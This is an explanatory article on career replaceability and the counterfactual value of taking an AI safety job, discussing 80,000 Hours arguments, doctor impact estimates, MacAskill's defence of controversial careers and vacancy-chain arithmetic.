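# Replaceability and the counterfactual value of filling an AI safety role

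## What it means to be replaceable in a job

Replaceability, in writing on career choice, is the degree to which someone else would have done a job as well if the person who holds it had never taken it. The idea matters most to people who choose their work for the good it does, since the good a person does in a job may be much larger than the good that depended on her taking it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses the usual example of a surgeon, asking the reader to imagine becoming one and performing 100 life-saving operations. Fewer than 100 of the lives saved depend on the reader's choice of career, because if the reader had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients.

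If someone else would have filled a doctor's job, she adds fewer lives than she seems to save, but this alone doesn't show how many fewer. 80,000 Hours, which promoted the argument in its early years and has since qualified it, points out that half of a large benefit is still a large benefit. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, used a harsher figure in a podcast conversation, Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), where he said that a doctor who seems to save 100 lives might add only 10. Both numbers are made up for illustration. Jeff Kaufman (2012) gave a more detailed example in *Replaceability*. His surgeon performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in all. If an unusually good surgeon saves 4,400 people and her replacement would have saved 4,000, her decision to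 take up surgery saves 400 more lives. If a poor surgeon saves only 3,600, 400 more people die than if her replacement had done the job.

### The jobs in question

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes many kinds of jobs. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Policy staff advise legislators and officials, security engineers protect the systems from theft and attack, and others run the organizations, train newcomers or decide which projects get grants. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Weronika Zurek (2026) reviewed openings from 540 organizations on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. She found 645 at six AI companies (253 of them at Anthropic), 440 at nonprofits, 386 at public institutions and 229 at universities.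 More than half of the public-sector openings came from the UK's AI Security Institute. These four groups cover less than half of the postings because she left many organizations, particularly small companies, unsorted. Employers asked for research skills most often, in 43% of postings, though information security came first at the AI companies. Zurek warns that many jobs never appear on a public board.

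MATS Research, which runs an AI safety training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field in late 2025. Its report distinguishes two jobs at the leading AI companies that outsiders tend to confuse. Researchers try out new safety ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into products without making the products worse at other things. The companies fill implementation posts largely from their own engineers.

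The AI safety labour market is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The author guessed each organization's headcount from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher, because the estimates for past years kept rising with each revision. Even if the field is twice as large as estimated, the runner-up for one post may well be a serious candidate for the next. There may also be more applicants soon, as Luisa Rodriguez, in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, urges 80,000 Hours' audience to leave other work, including work that saves lives, for AI safety. Someone who follows that advice and gets a post will often have been chosen over another person who wanted it for the same reasons.

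### Some terms

The runner-up is the candidate the organization would have hired if the chosen candidate had not applied or had turned down the offer. This person is not always second on the organization's list, because the second choice may have taken another offer by then. Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens if a person takes a role and what would have happened otherwise.

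The gap is the value the chosen candidate produces minus the value the runner-up would have produced. It is a difference in results, which can be much larger or smaller than the difference in ability. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* illustrates this with fundraising. If the chosen fundraiser raises $1 million and the next-best candidate would have raised $800,000, the gap is $200,000. But if the job depends on one conversation with one new donor, a slightly more skilful fundraiser may raise $1 million and a slightly less skilful one nothing.

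Redeployment is what a displaced runner-up goes on to do, net of any further displacement she causes. She may take a job that would have gone to a third person, who may then displace a fourth.

A fixed slot is a position that exists no matter who applies and that exactly one person will fill, such as an AI adviser post at a ministry with the budget for only one. Todd, in the conversation with Koehler and colleagues, gave the example of British barristers. He believed that the profession caps its numbers, though he did not know who set the cap, and inferred that any one entrant is very replaceable. The opposite extreme is an employer that hires everyone above a certain standard.

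People use "replaceability" in two opposite senses. In the ordinary sense, which is the one used here, a highly replaceable person is one whose absence would make little difference. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good), defines it as the degree to which a person's impact in a role would vary if the next most likely candidate held the position. Read literally, that gives the highest score to the person whom nobody can match. Todd's "replaceability factor", the lives truly added divided by the lives apparently saved, is reversed in the same way. His doctor scores 10%, and a doctor whose absence would make no difference scores zero. Koehler remarked on the confusion at the time.

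### An equation for the value of a hire

Call the chosen candidate A and the runner-up B. What A adds to the world by taking the job is

value added = vA − q(vB − uB) − oA

where

- vA is the value that A produces in the role;
- vB is the value that B would produce in it;
- q is the chance that hiring A displaces B;
- uB is the value of B's redeployment if A does displace her;
- oA is the value of what A would have done otherwise.

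The equation is this reference's own bookkeeping, not a published model. It follows from comparing two worlds.

In the first world A takes the job and produces vA. With probability q this pushes B out, and she contributes uB from wherever she lands. With probability 1 − q the organization finds room for B as well, and she contributes vB. The two of them together are worth

vA + q·uB + (1 − q)·vB.

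In the second world A stays away. B does the job and produces vB, while A does something else worth oA, for a total of

vB + oA.

Subtracting the second total from the first cancels one whole vB and leaves vA + q·uB − q·vB − oA, which is the equation above. People the hire does not affect contribute the same amount in both worlds, so their contributions also cancel.

The derivation seems to miss the case in which the post would have stayed empty without A, perhaps because no other applicant was good enough or none would accept the salary. Then A displaces nobody, q is zero, and A's contribution counts in full, but only until the organization would have found someone else. If that would have taken six months, q is zero for six months and higher after that.

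### Four views as settings of the equation

Disagreements about replaceability are mostly about q and uB. Suppose that A would produce $500,000 of value a year in the role and B would produce $400,000, where each figure is the size of the donation that would do as much good. Suppose also that A would otherwise do nothing of value, so oA is zero.

On the gap view, A fills a fixed slot and B's next job does not count, so q = 1 and uB = 0. A therefore adds 500 − 400 = 100. The same calculation applies to Kaufman's good surgeon, who saves 4,400 − 4,000 = 400 additional lives.

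On the chain view, A also displaces B, but we can expect B to find other work worth nearly as much, once we count the effects of the job moves she sets off. If uB is 400, the same as vB, the bracket is zero and A adds 500.

On the growth view, A doesn't push anyone out, because a good organization that meets two good candidates will find the money and the work for both. So q is close to 0, and A again adds 500.

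The chain view and the growth view thus give the same number for different reasons, so one could be wrong even if the other is right. The chain view fails if rejected candidates mostly leave the field, and the growth view fails if the organization had the budget for only one salary. The growth view's 500 may also need adjusting, because when A joins alongside B instead of replacing her, the most valuable tasks may already be taken. Todd makes this point about doctors. By his figure, Britain has around 100,000, and one more will on average treat less urgent cases than the rest. So vA may differ between the growth view and the gap view. In a young organization, it could even be higher on the growth view, since a few extra people allow everyone to specialize.

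The settings do not have to be extreme, either. Todd reasoned that in ordinary labour markets, a new entrant pushes wages down a little, employers respond by hiring a little more, and the profession grows by a fraction of a person. He guessed that the fraction was about a half on average, which Koehler called suspiciously convenient. With q at 0.5 and uB at 0, A adds 500 − 200 = 300.

The motives view holds that B's safety motivation, meaning how far the aim of reducing risks from AI guides her choices at work, affects both vB and uB. It does not fix a value for any one term. If the slot is fixed and B is a committed runner-up who would produce 400 in the role and 300 elsewhere, A adds 500 − (400 − 300) = 400. If B instead merely wants an interesting job, and would produce 100 in the role because she would choose her projects badly and nothing for safety elsewhere, A adds 500 − (100 − 0)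 = 400 again. Only the difference between vB and uB affects the result, so B's commitment does not by itself show whether A is more or less needed. A adds least when B would do the job well but would do nothing else for safety if she didn't get it.

The difference can also be negative. 80,000 Hours notes in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* that it is sometimes worth a person taking a role they would do no better than their replacement, in order to free the replacement for something else. If A and B would each produce 400 in the role, and B would instead take a job where she produces 600, the difference is 400 − 600 = −200. A therefore adds 400 − (−200) = 600, more than the 400 A produces directly.

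### What the chosen candidate gives up

Setting oA at zero simplified the arithmetic, but almost anyone good enough to get such a job has something else worth doing. Suppose that A's alternative is a well-paid job from which she would donate $150,000 a year, a plan known as earning to give. On the gap view, the AI safety job comes out at 100 − 150 = −50, and she should turn it down. On the chain and growth views, it comes out at 350, and she should take it. The answers differ only because the views make different assumptions about B's prospects and the organization's budget.

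Replaceability also applies to the candidate's alternative. If A would otherwise work at another nonprofit, she would have displaced someone there too, so oA should count only what she would have added, which may be much less than what she would have produced. This correction reduces the value of large donations less. 80,000 Hours argues that money from someone who gives away 30% or more of her income would very likely not have gone to charity otherwise, because so few people give at that rate. A candidate who discounts the AI safety job for replaceability but doesn't discount her other options will undervalue the job relative to them.

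### How large a gap to expect

The gap of 100 in the worked case was assumed, and it is fairly small. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme values account for much of the total, so the best can far exceed the next best. The year's bestselling novel, for example, may sell twice as many copies as the one in second place. Height is not heavy-tailed, and the tallest person in a town is seldom more than an inch or two taller than the second tallest. Todd thinks job performance is more like book sales, and that the top candidate in a hiring round might plausibly have twice the impact of the one who just misses out. If so, vB in the example is 250 instead of 400, and A adds 250 even if the slot is fixed and the runner-up goes on to do nothing.

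## The view that you add only the gap over the runner-up

If the best candidate has twice the impact of the next one, as Todd supposed, then even a fully replaceable hire adds a great deal. But the people who first pressed the replaceability argument, including Todd, tended to assume that the two candidates would be nearly equal, because jobs with a social purpose attract many applicants, and the more people compete for a place, the more likely it is that the employer turned away someone almost as good as the person it hired. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post that the organization now marks as out of date, concluded that most people who take a conventionally ethical job make a difference of "almost zero", however much good they do directly.

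The case for this view is strong because someone deciding whether to take a job needs to know what will change if she does, and whatever would happen either way can't count in favour of taking it. In *Replaceability*, Kaufman imagines a surgeon who gets sick of the work and retires at 47, when she would otherwise have performed about 2,000 more life-saving operations. Her colleagues cover for her while the hospital finds a replacement, and those 2,000 patients live anyway. Kaufman distinguishes the good that happens because of a person's choices from the good that happens through her but because of other people's choices. Similarly, if a funder has agreed to pay for an AI safety researcher and an organization has chosen the project, much of the good the researcher does depends on their decisions rather than hers.

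The difference a person makes can also be negative, as it was for Kaufman's poor surgeon. The early 80,000 Hours post describes someone who comes round after a car crash, pushes the paramedics away from his injured mother and gives her first aid himself. He saves her life but leaves her with permanent spinal damage, when the paramedics would have brought her to a full recovery. Hiring can also make things worse, because interviews don't always identify the better candidate. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* suggests that the choice between top candidates for banking jobs is "probably pretty random". If an employer chose at random between two finalists, the average gap would be zero, and about half the winners would do the job worse than the person they beat.

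### What an extra doctor adds

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2006 that doctors cannot take full credit for the value of their services, as he recalled in *Docs Not So Helpful* on Overcoming Bias. 80,000 Hours first seriously tried to quantify the point in a 2012 series by Gregory Lewis, a British doctor. Lewis (2015) reposted the series on his own site as *How many lives does a doctor save?*, with a final part largely by Todd.

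Lewis first estimated how much good the average doctor does. He used an inventory of medical treatments by the researcher John Bunker, who credited medicine with 5 to 5.5 of the years added to life expectancy since 1900, less 0.5 to 1 year for the harm it causes. Lewis took the net gain as 4.5 years and added 2.5 for relief from disability, for a total of seven quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each worth one year in full health) per person. He multiplied this by the UK population of 62.6 million, divided by about 172,000 doctors, and got about 2,600 QALYs per medical career, or very roughly 90 lives. He considered this an upper bound, partly because he gave nurses and scientists no credit.

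The next step was to ask what one more doctor would add, given the less urgent work left to do. Lewis estimated this in three ways:

- He fitted a curve to life expectancy and doctors per head across countries, which gave 950 QALYs per additional career.
- He ran a regression on data from richer countries, allowing for income and health spending, which gave about 670. The effect of doctors in this regression was not statistically significant.
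- He fitted a similar curve to World Health Organization figures on the burden of disease, which gave about 645.

He settled on 760 QALYs, or about 25 lives.

Only then did Todd bring in replaceability. If doctors were equally skilled and their number were fixed, he noted, a new entrant would add nothing. But he allowed for the effect of new entrants on pay and hiring, described in the previous section, and estimated that the number of doctors rises by 0.6, so the newcomer displaces 0.4 of a doctor. He also supposed that the displaced doctors come from the bottom tenth, with about 55% of the average doctor's output. In the terms of the equation in the previous section, q is 0.4 and vB is 0.55 of vA, so an average entrant adds

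1 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.78

of what a wholly additional doctor would. Todd rounded this to 0.8 and arrived at 600 QALYs, or about 20 lives, with a plausible range of 360 to 1,300.

Todd's 0.6 looks like a slip. He assumed that a 1% change in pay changes the number of doctors employers want by 0.5% and the number of people willing to work by 0.75%. The textbook formula for the effect of an extra worker divides the employers' figure by the sum of the two, which gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Todd's 0.6 comes from dividing the workers' figure by the sum instead. That can't be right in general, because if employers had a fixed number of posts whatever the pay, each new applicant would still create a whole extra post. The correction makes little difference here, giving 1 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67, or about 510 QALYs and 17 lives. Todd also warned that regulated pay and capped medical school places may keep the market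 out of equilibrium anyway.

On a strict gap view, q would be 1. With the same guess about skill, the new doctor would add 45% of 760 QALYs, or about 11 lives. So even the best-known calculation by supporters of the argument used a milder assumption than the gap view. The calculation also left out anything useful the displaced doctors might do instead.

Lewis revised the series in 2023 and reached much lower figures. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* puts a doctor's average impact at about 2,100 disability-adjusted life years averted (each a year of healthy life lost), or 70 lives. *Part 2* uses a new curve across countries to lower this to about seven lives for one additional doctor. Allowing for wealth, education and other influences on health halves that figure, though the remaining effect isn't statistically significant. Lewis then suggests dividing by at least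 two because other staff deserve credit, and by at least two again because medical schools have a set number of places and would admit someone else. His final guess is one or two lives per career.

In both versions, most of the reduction comes from diminishing returns. Replaceability lowers the older estimate from 760 to 600 and accounts for roughly one halving in the newer estimate's fall from 70 lives to one or two. Lewis studied a profession of around 200,000 people in one country, whereas the AI safety field has about 1,100 people worldwide, on the headcount given earlier. The next AI safety researcher may also face diminishing returns, but we can't tell from the doctor figures how steep the decline would be.

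### MacAskill's defence of controversial jobs

The philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the argument its academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013; in print 2014). He describes a graduate named Sophie with two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or she can take a lucrative job that pays an average of $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of her salary. If she would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, she saves one additional life a week by joining. If she takes the lucrative job, she also displaces someone, but that person would probably have donated little, so nearly all of her donations are additional.

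MacAskill combines this with other arguments for giving. He guesses that a typical graduate could pay for two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. He therefore concludes that she does 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good by donating. Replaceability supplies only the last factor of two. Without it the answer would be 20, and with the nine-in-ten replacement from his example it would be 200. He would therefore favor donating however replaceable charity workers are, but his conclusion relies heavily on the tenfold difference between charities.

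The second half of the paper relies much more on replaceability. MacAskill argues that donating from a well-paid but morally controversial career is often better than donating from a less well-paid, innocuous one. In one example, Sophie could take a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she turns it down, someone else will take it and cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted, so nobody is worse off if she takes it, and the people she donates to are better off. Wheat speculation is a harder case for his argument, because Sophie would make different trades from her replacement and so harm different people. He replies that she foresees this harm without intending it, and that large enough donations can justify it. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing.

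He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. Being worse at a job than the runner-up is a benefit when the work itself does harm.

The petrochemical example works only if the number of jobs is fixed and the runner-up does no harm elsewhere. If the displaced engineer joins another oil company, or if one more willing engineer lets the industry hire a little more, Sophie's choice raises emissions somewhat. Anyone who accepts Todd's partial displacement for doctors should accept it for engineers too. MacAskill grants in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than he describes, but holds that his basic point survives. *The replaceability effect* mentions the same complication for bankers, who may push someone else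 out of a job in turn, but sets it aside, arguing that competition in banking makes all such effects small.

### When the runner-up wants the same things

Sophie's case for the lucrative job depended on a difference in motives, since her replacement would not have given the money away. This difference may largely disappear at a charity or research nonprofit. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* applies the argument to such employers, where the next-best candidate probably has similar values and skills. There may also be many such candidates. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes hundreds of people in the effective altruism movement competing for posts at the same nonprofits, some of which ask for little more than a year of loosely defined experience.

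On this view, the value you add lies in the chance of doing something the runner-up could not or would not do. You may have a rare skill, or already hold a security clearance when an emergency leaves no time for normal hiring. Some jobs are so badly paid, dangerous or exhausting that people keep leaving them. A new employee can also notice things that equally committed colleagues would miss. The post's example is a civil servant working on a pandemic strategy who suggests covering laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks.

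The post also says that anyone who gets an offer is almost certainly better than the next candidate. This is more optimistic than the remark about random selection in banking, and the two can't both be true of the same hiring round. An offer is some evidence that a candidate is better, but its strength depends on how well the employer can tell good candidates apart.

In the comments, one reader suggested that programmers and research assistants have a large counterfactual impact because they save other people's time. The reply was that an assistant adds nothing if someone else would have done the job equally well, because the time would have been saved anyway. This strict form of the gap view leaves out a benefit described in the post itself, that a new hire frees the runner-up to improve another charity.

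### Four ways of counting

In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the comparison with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticized it for ignoring that one replacement leads to another.

Suppose five researchers want four equally important posts, and they would produce 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 units of useful work in any of them. The weakest gets no post and does no other useful work. If the best researcher leaves the field, the other four fill the posts, and total output falls from 34 to 30.

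Crediting her with everything she produces puts her impact at 10. Subtracting what the runner-up would have produced in her post leaves 1. Subtracting the output of someone barely good enough to enter the field gives 4. Baseball statisticians make a similar comparison between a player and a substitute the team could easily call up. Comparing everything that happens with her and without her also gives 4 here. This last method is correct by definition, but outside a toy example nobody can observe both worlds.

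The table adds two variations. In the first, work in the best researcher's post counts double. In the second, the posts are equal again, but the runner-up would leave the field rather than take a different post.

| Way of counting | Equal posts | Her post counts double | Runner-up would leave the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she produces | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Minus the runner-up's output | 1 | 2 | 1 |
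| Minus the barely qualified person's output | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Full comparison of the two worlds | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Subtracting the runner-up's output from the hire's understates her impact when displaced people move into other useful posts, but is exactly right when the runner-up leaves the field. The baseball method is right when everyone moves along and the posts matter equally, but overstates her impact in the other two cases. Crediting her with her entire output is wrong in all three cases.

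### What 80,000 Hours took back in 2015

By 2015 the argument was affecting people's choices. In *The bittersweetness of replaceability*, Rieber (2015) recalls planning to become an infectious disease researcher, then reading about replaceability, which felt like "a gut punch". Rieber concluded that a competitive research post would be futile because other applicants were roughly as good, and became deeply depressed for a time.

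Later the same month 80,000 Hours published its partial retraction, in which Todd gave several reasons for caution. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, in which case the candidate isn't replaceable at all. The top candidate may be much better than the next, and Todd noted that organizations often report difficulty hiring. The person the top candidate displaces can work for another socially useful organization, and the effects of that are hard to trace. Todd's last reason, mentioned earlier, was that half of a large impact is still large.

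These objections target different claims. A large difference between candidates is compatible with the gap view and undermines only the further claim that the gap is usually close to zero. If the post would otherwise go unfilled, or the runner-up does useful work elsewhere, the gap is the wrong quantity to calculate. The point about halves shows that a job may be well worth taking even after a discount for replaceability. Todd offered no measurements for any of this, so the retraction is a reason to be unsure about the discount but doesn't show that it is small. Later sections discuss the figures employers have given.

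He was firmer about harmful jobs. Even if half the harm a person does in a job would have happened without her, the other half may still be a lot. He added that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it anyway, so it is wrong to shoot a man just before a hitman does. MacAskill had appealed to a different case, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died regardless. Shooting the hitman's target saves nobody, so a person could consistently condemn it and still think Jim should act. But the hitman case does show that "someone else would have done it" is not a sufficient defence.

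80,000 Hours kept the central distinction between what a person does directly and what depends on her choice. Todd still held that a job which does good may add nothing, or do net harm if the person performs worse than her replacement, and that careers advice which ignores this is shallow. He also still thought replaceability was a reason to favour earning to give, but now a relatively weak one. He regretted having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version, in which direct impact typically came to almost nothing, and having used it as a partial defence of harmful work. He apologized to anyone this had discouraged from taking jobs at high-impact organizations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours".

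He advised researching the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the candidate. Failing that, he suggested relying on steadier considerations, such as whether the organization does important work and whether the person is suited to the job.

### When the gap is the right answer

The gap view sets q at 1 and uB at zero in the equation for the value of a hire. For q to be 1, there must be one fixed slot that the runner-up would have filled at once and for as long as the chosen candidate. The ministry adviser's post comes close to meeting this condition if a second candidate is ready to start. Kuhn objects in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms don't come close, because they hire every qualified person they can find.

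uB is zero only if the runner-up would do nothing useful after being turned down. Perhaps she would go back to commercial law and do nothing further about AI. Taking a job outside AI safety doesn't guarantee that uB is zero, because she might do good there or donate part of her salary.

Putting a figure on vB also requires knowing who the runner-up is. Without that, the formula is still correct, but the candidate can't use it. She rarely knows who came second, and the employer can only estimate how well that person would have done.

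Small departures from these conditions matter most when the candidates are close. Suppose the chosen candidate would produce $500,000 of value a year and the runner-up $490,000, a gap of $10,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the organization would have made room for both, the value added rises to $500,000 − 0.9 × $490,000 = $59,000. If the slot is certainly fixed but the runner-up goes on to do $100,000 of good elsewhere, the value added is $110,000. The closer the two candidates are, the more precisely someone has to know the organization's budget and the runner-up's plans before concluding that taking the job would change almost nothing.

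## The view that displaced candidates do good elsewhere

When an organization rejects a good candidate, she usually does something else with her time, and comparing her with the person hired leaves that out. AGB, a commenter on the EA Forum, explained this using the two candidates described earlier, A and B, who would produce $500,000 and $400,000 of value a year for an employer. AGB used the term "Level 0" thinking for the conclusion that A's application makes the world $100,000 a year better off.

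"Level 1" thinking also counts what B does next. According to AGB, people in effective altruism typically assumed that B would find something almost as valuable as the $400,000 job she missed. If so, A should treat her own work as worth close to $500,000. AGB had come to doubt the assumption about B after seeing how many good applicants were struggling to find such work.

### What A is worth to her employer and to the field

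AGB concluded from this that the employer should spend at most $100,000 a year on bringing A into its pool of applicants, whether through a higher salary or a longer search, because she would do $500,000 of work a year and B, whom it would otherwise hire, would do $400,000. But if B finds equally good work elsewhere, AGB reasoned, the field as a whole gains the full $500,000 and should be willing to pay that much.

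AGB was replying to someone who hired for several nonprofits and felt no need to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations for a good applicant. This recruiter was puzzled by surveys in which the leaders of similar organizations seemed to put enormous values on their recent hires. AGB answered that the recruiter and the leaders might not disagree about the applicants. The recruiter was describing what an applicant was worth to his own organization, and the leaders may have been describing what she was worth to everyone.

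Economists call a benefit to someone who didn't pay for it a positive externality, and they expect people to spend too little on producing such benefits. The organization that hires B gets $400,000 of work a year without having spent anything to attract A. That could be a reason for a funder who cares about the entire field to pay for outreach and training that no single employer would buy. Suppose a programme costs $300,000 for each year of work it secures from someone like A. An employer that would gain $100,000 should refuse to pay for it. A funder who accepts level 1 thinking should pay, because the field gains $500,000, which is $200,000 more than the programme costs. But if B gives up and does nothing useful, the field gains only $100,000, which is $200,000 less than the programme costs. So the assumption about B matters to the people who run and fund recruitment programmes as well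 as to A.

### Where a displaced candidate might go

Todd made the same argument in the conversation with Koehler and colleagues. He added that if someone equally skilled would otherwise have taken the job, A frees that person to do something else, and if nobody else would have taken it, everything A does in the job is additional. Either way, the world has about one more person doing useful work. He also thought this was common sense, because people do sometimes achieve things, and nobody could if newcomers only ever replaced one another.

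The appeal to common sense shows that newcomers add something, but not how much. Koehler asked Todd to imagine that there were only a hundred opportunities to do great work on the most pressing problems. If A takes the hundredth, none is left for B. Todd agreed that A would then be more replaceable, but replied that B could always earn to give, which he took to include holding a moderately paid job and donating more as a result. He accepted that this might be worth much less than the job she had missed. If B earns $80,000 and gives away a tenth of it, for example, A adds $500,000 − ($400,000 − $8,000) = $108,000, hardly more than the $100,000 gap between A's and B's value in the job.

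B may have better options than this. Todd pointed out earlier in the conversation that governments, universities, foundations and other nonprofits already employ people on important problems, and that a motivated person can get one of those jobs and work on the relevant issues there. He was arguing that an extra person is often worth more than an extra $100,000, but the point also applies to displaced candidates. A ministry probably has a fixed number of posts, so B would displace someone else by joining it. But that person may never have thought about AI, in which case B could make more difference at the ministry than at a nonprofit where the next applicant was as committed as she was.

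The value of B's redeployment therefore depends on what would have happened in the job she takes next, and on what becomes of anyone she displaces from it. Sociologists and economists have worked out how to add up a very similar series of moves.

### Vacancy chains

In *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), the sociologist Harrison White studied what happens after a job becomes vacant. An employer often hires someone who already has a similar job, which leaves her old employer with a vacancy, and so on. Blum, Roth and Rothblum (1997), in *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration in Senior-Level Labor Markets*, explain that White treated such a chain as a Markov process, in which the probability of each possible next step depends only on where the vacancy is now. He applied the idea to Protestant pastors. When the pastor of a large church retired, the vacancy tended to pass through several churches, because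 large churches often hired pastors from other large or medium-sized ones. A small church was more likely to promote an assistant pastor, which ended the chain. In American college football, too, the longest chains begin when a head coach leaves one of the most prestigious teams.

Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson (2002), in *Job Vacancy Chains in Metropolitan Labor Markets*, trace the idea further back, to housing research in the 1950s and 1960s. They also list later applications, including to orchestral musicians and to hermit crabs, which move into one another's empty shells.

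A vacancy chain ends when the job goes to someone who leaves no job behind, such as a person who was unemployed, or when the employer abolishes the post. Let s be the chance that the chain continues for another link, meaning that filling one vacancy opens another that someone also fills. The first vacancy counts as one, there is a chance s of a second, a chance s² of a third, and so on, so the average number of vacancies filled is

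1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s).

If s is 0.5, the average chain fills two vacancies. For an American city in ordinary times, Persky and colleagues guess that newcomers to the area and people without jobs fill about 30% of vacancies and that another 5% disappear. That makes s 0.65, so the average chain fills about three vacancies.

If A retires, B might move into her post, C into B's, and someone from outside into C's. A displacement chain works in reverse. If A arrives and takes the post B would have gotten, B takes one that would have gone to C, and C has to look elsewhere. B loses only an offer, not a job she already holds. The chain ends when a displaced person leaves the field or finds a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or not existed.

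High unemployment shortens both kinds of chain. Employers become more likely to hire someone without a job, which ends a vacancy chain. Persky and colleagues cite an estimate that movement along vacancy chains accounted for half of job mobility in Germany when labour was scarce, and less than a tenth when it was plentiful. Displacement chains also end sooner, because a person who misses out on one job struggles to find another. Level 1 thinking is therefore most plausible in a field with many openings and few qualified applicants.

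Real chains of either kind are hard to trace. Persky and colleagues say it is often impossible to find out who now holds a job that someone else has left. They instead used an American household survey with usable records of about 600 people a year taking new positions. They estimated how often people moved into each wage group from each of the others, and built typical chains from these separate moves. A displacement chain leaves even less evidence, because it depends on which jobs people would have taken if A had stayed away.

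Blum and colleagues give some reason to think that the end of a vacancy chain isn't arbitrary. They start from a settled labour market, where no employer and worker would both prefer each other to what they have, and then let some workers retire or some new posts appear. If every employer and worker has a definite order of preference and acts on it, the market settles into the same final arrangement whichever employer makes its offers first. But predicting where a displaced runner-up would end up requires knowing everyone's preferences. The result also fails if hiring stops before the chain is complete, because the outcome then depends on who makes the first offer.

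There is better evidence on whether jobs outlast the people in them. In *Jobs and Matches*, Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report that employers classify 56% of vacancies as replacements for people who quit, whereas economists' standard model treats every opening as a new job that disappears when the worker leaves. A replacement post looks much like a fixed slot, since it existed before the new holder and may well exist after her. If B's next job is of this kind, she has probably displaced someone by taking it. However, the figure covers ordinary employers, not AI safety organizations in particular, and an employer that replaces everyone who leaves may still create an extra post for an unusually good applicant.

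### Adding up a displacement chain

The value of a displacement chain follows from the equation for the value of a hire. The derivation is this reference's own arithmetic. A takes a fixed slot, so she certainly displaces B, and A would otherwise have done nothing of value. After that,

- s is the chance that B finds another job in the field;
- v is the value she produces in it;
- q is the chance that she displaces someone by taking it;
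- g is how much worse that person would have done the same job;
- u is the value of B's redeployment, after counting all later displacement.

Suppose B finds another job. She produces v, but with probability q she displaces a third person, C, who would have produced v − g in the same post. C then looks for other work too. If she faces the same odds as B did, her redeployment is also worth u. So the job adds

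v − q(v − g − u).

B finds a job like this with probability s, and for now we can count her as producing nothing if she doesn't. Her redeployment is therefore worth

u = s[v − q(v − g − u)].

This has u on both sides. Multiplying out gives u = s[(1 − q)v + qg] + sq·u, and collecting the terms in u gives

u = s[(1 − q)v + qg]/(1 − sq).

If A is better than B by the same amount g, then A adds g in the first post and u through B's work elsewhere, for a total of g + u.

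The simplest case is the one in which every slot in the field is fixed. Then q = 1, the term in v vanishes, and u = sg/(1 − s). A's total is

g + sg/(1 − s) = g/(1 − s).

This is the gap multiplied by 1/(1 − s), the same multiplier as for vacancy chains. The multiplier is also the average number of posts that end up with a better person because A joined the field. B's next job might be extremely valuable, but if someone almost as good would have done it anyway, B adds only the difference between them, just as A did.

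The table shows three cases with v = 400 and g = 100, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Chance B finds another job in the field (s) | Chance she displaces someone there (q) | Value of B's redeployment (u) | Value A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 167 | 267 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 409 | 509 |

In the middle row, for example, u is 0.5 × (0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 100)/(1 − 0.25), or 125/0.75. All three totals are well above the level 0 estimate of $100,000. But if B has only an even chance of finding another job in the field, A adds at most about half the level 1 estimate.

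In the bottom row, A adds 509, more than the 500 she produces herself, because of a simplification in the formula. C would have produced only 300 in the job that B took, but the formula uses 400 for her output if she finds another job. That could be right if the other job suited her better, but it can't be right if she is simply less able than B.

We can check how much this simplification matters by supposing that ability stays with the person, so that A produces 500 in any post, B 400, C 300, and so on down to someone who produces nothing. If we work up from the last person, A adds 194, 255 and 442 in the three cases instead of 200, 267 and 509. The simplification therefore causes little error when chains are short and much more when they are long. With s at 0.9 and every slot fixed, the formula gives 1,000, twice A's own output, while this calculation gives 410.

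If every slot on the ladder is fixed, A adds her own output minus that of the last person pushed out, as in the earlier comparison with baseball substitutes. She then adds the full 500 she produces only if that person would have contributed nothing, and employers try not to hire people like that. Otherwise, for her to add the full 500, the chain has to end in a job that would have stayed empty or would not have been created, so that no one is pushed out. The chain view therefore depends on some organization further down the line having room for one more person, which is the growth view's claim about A's own employer.

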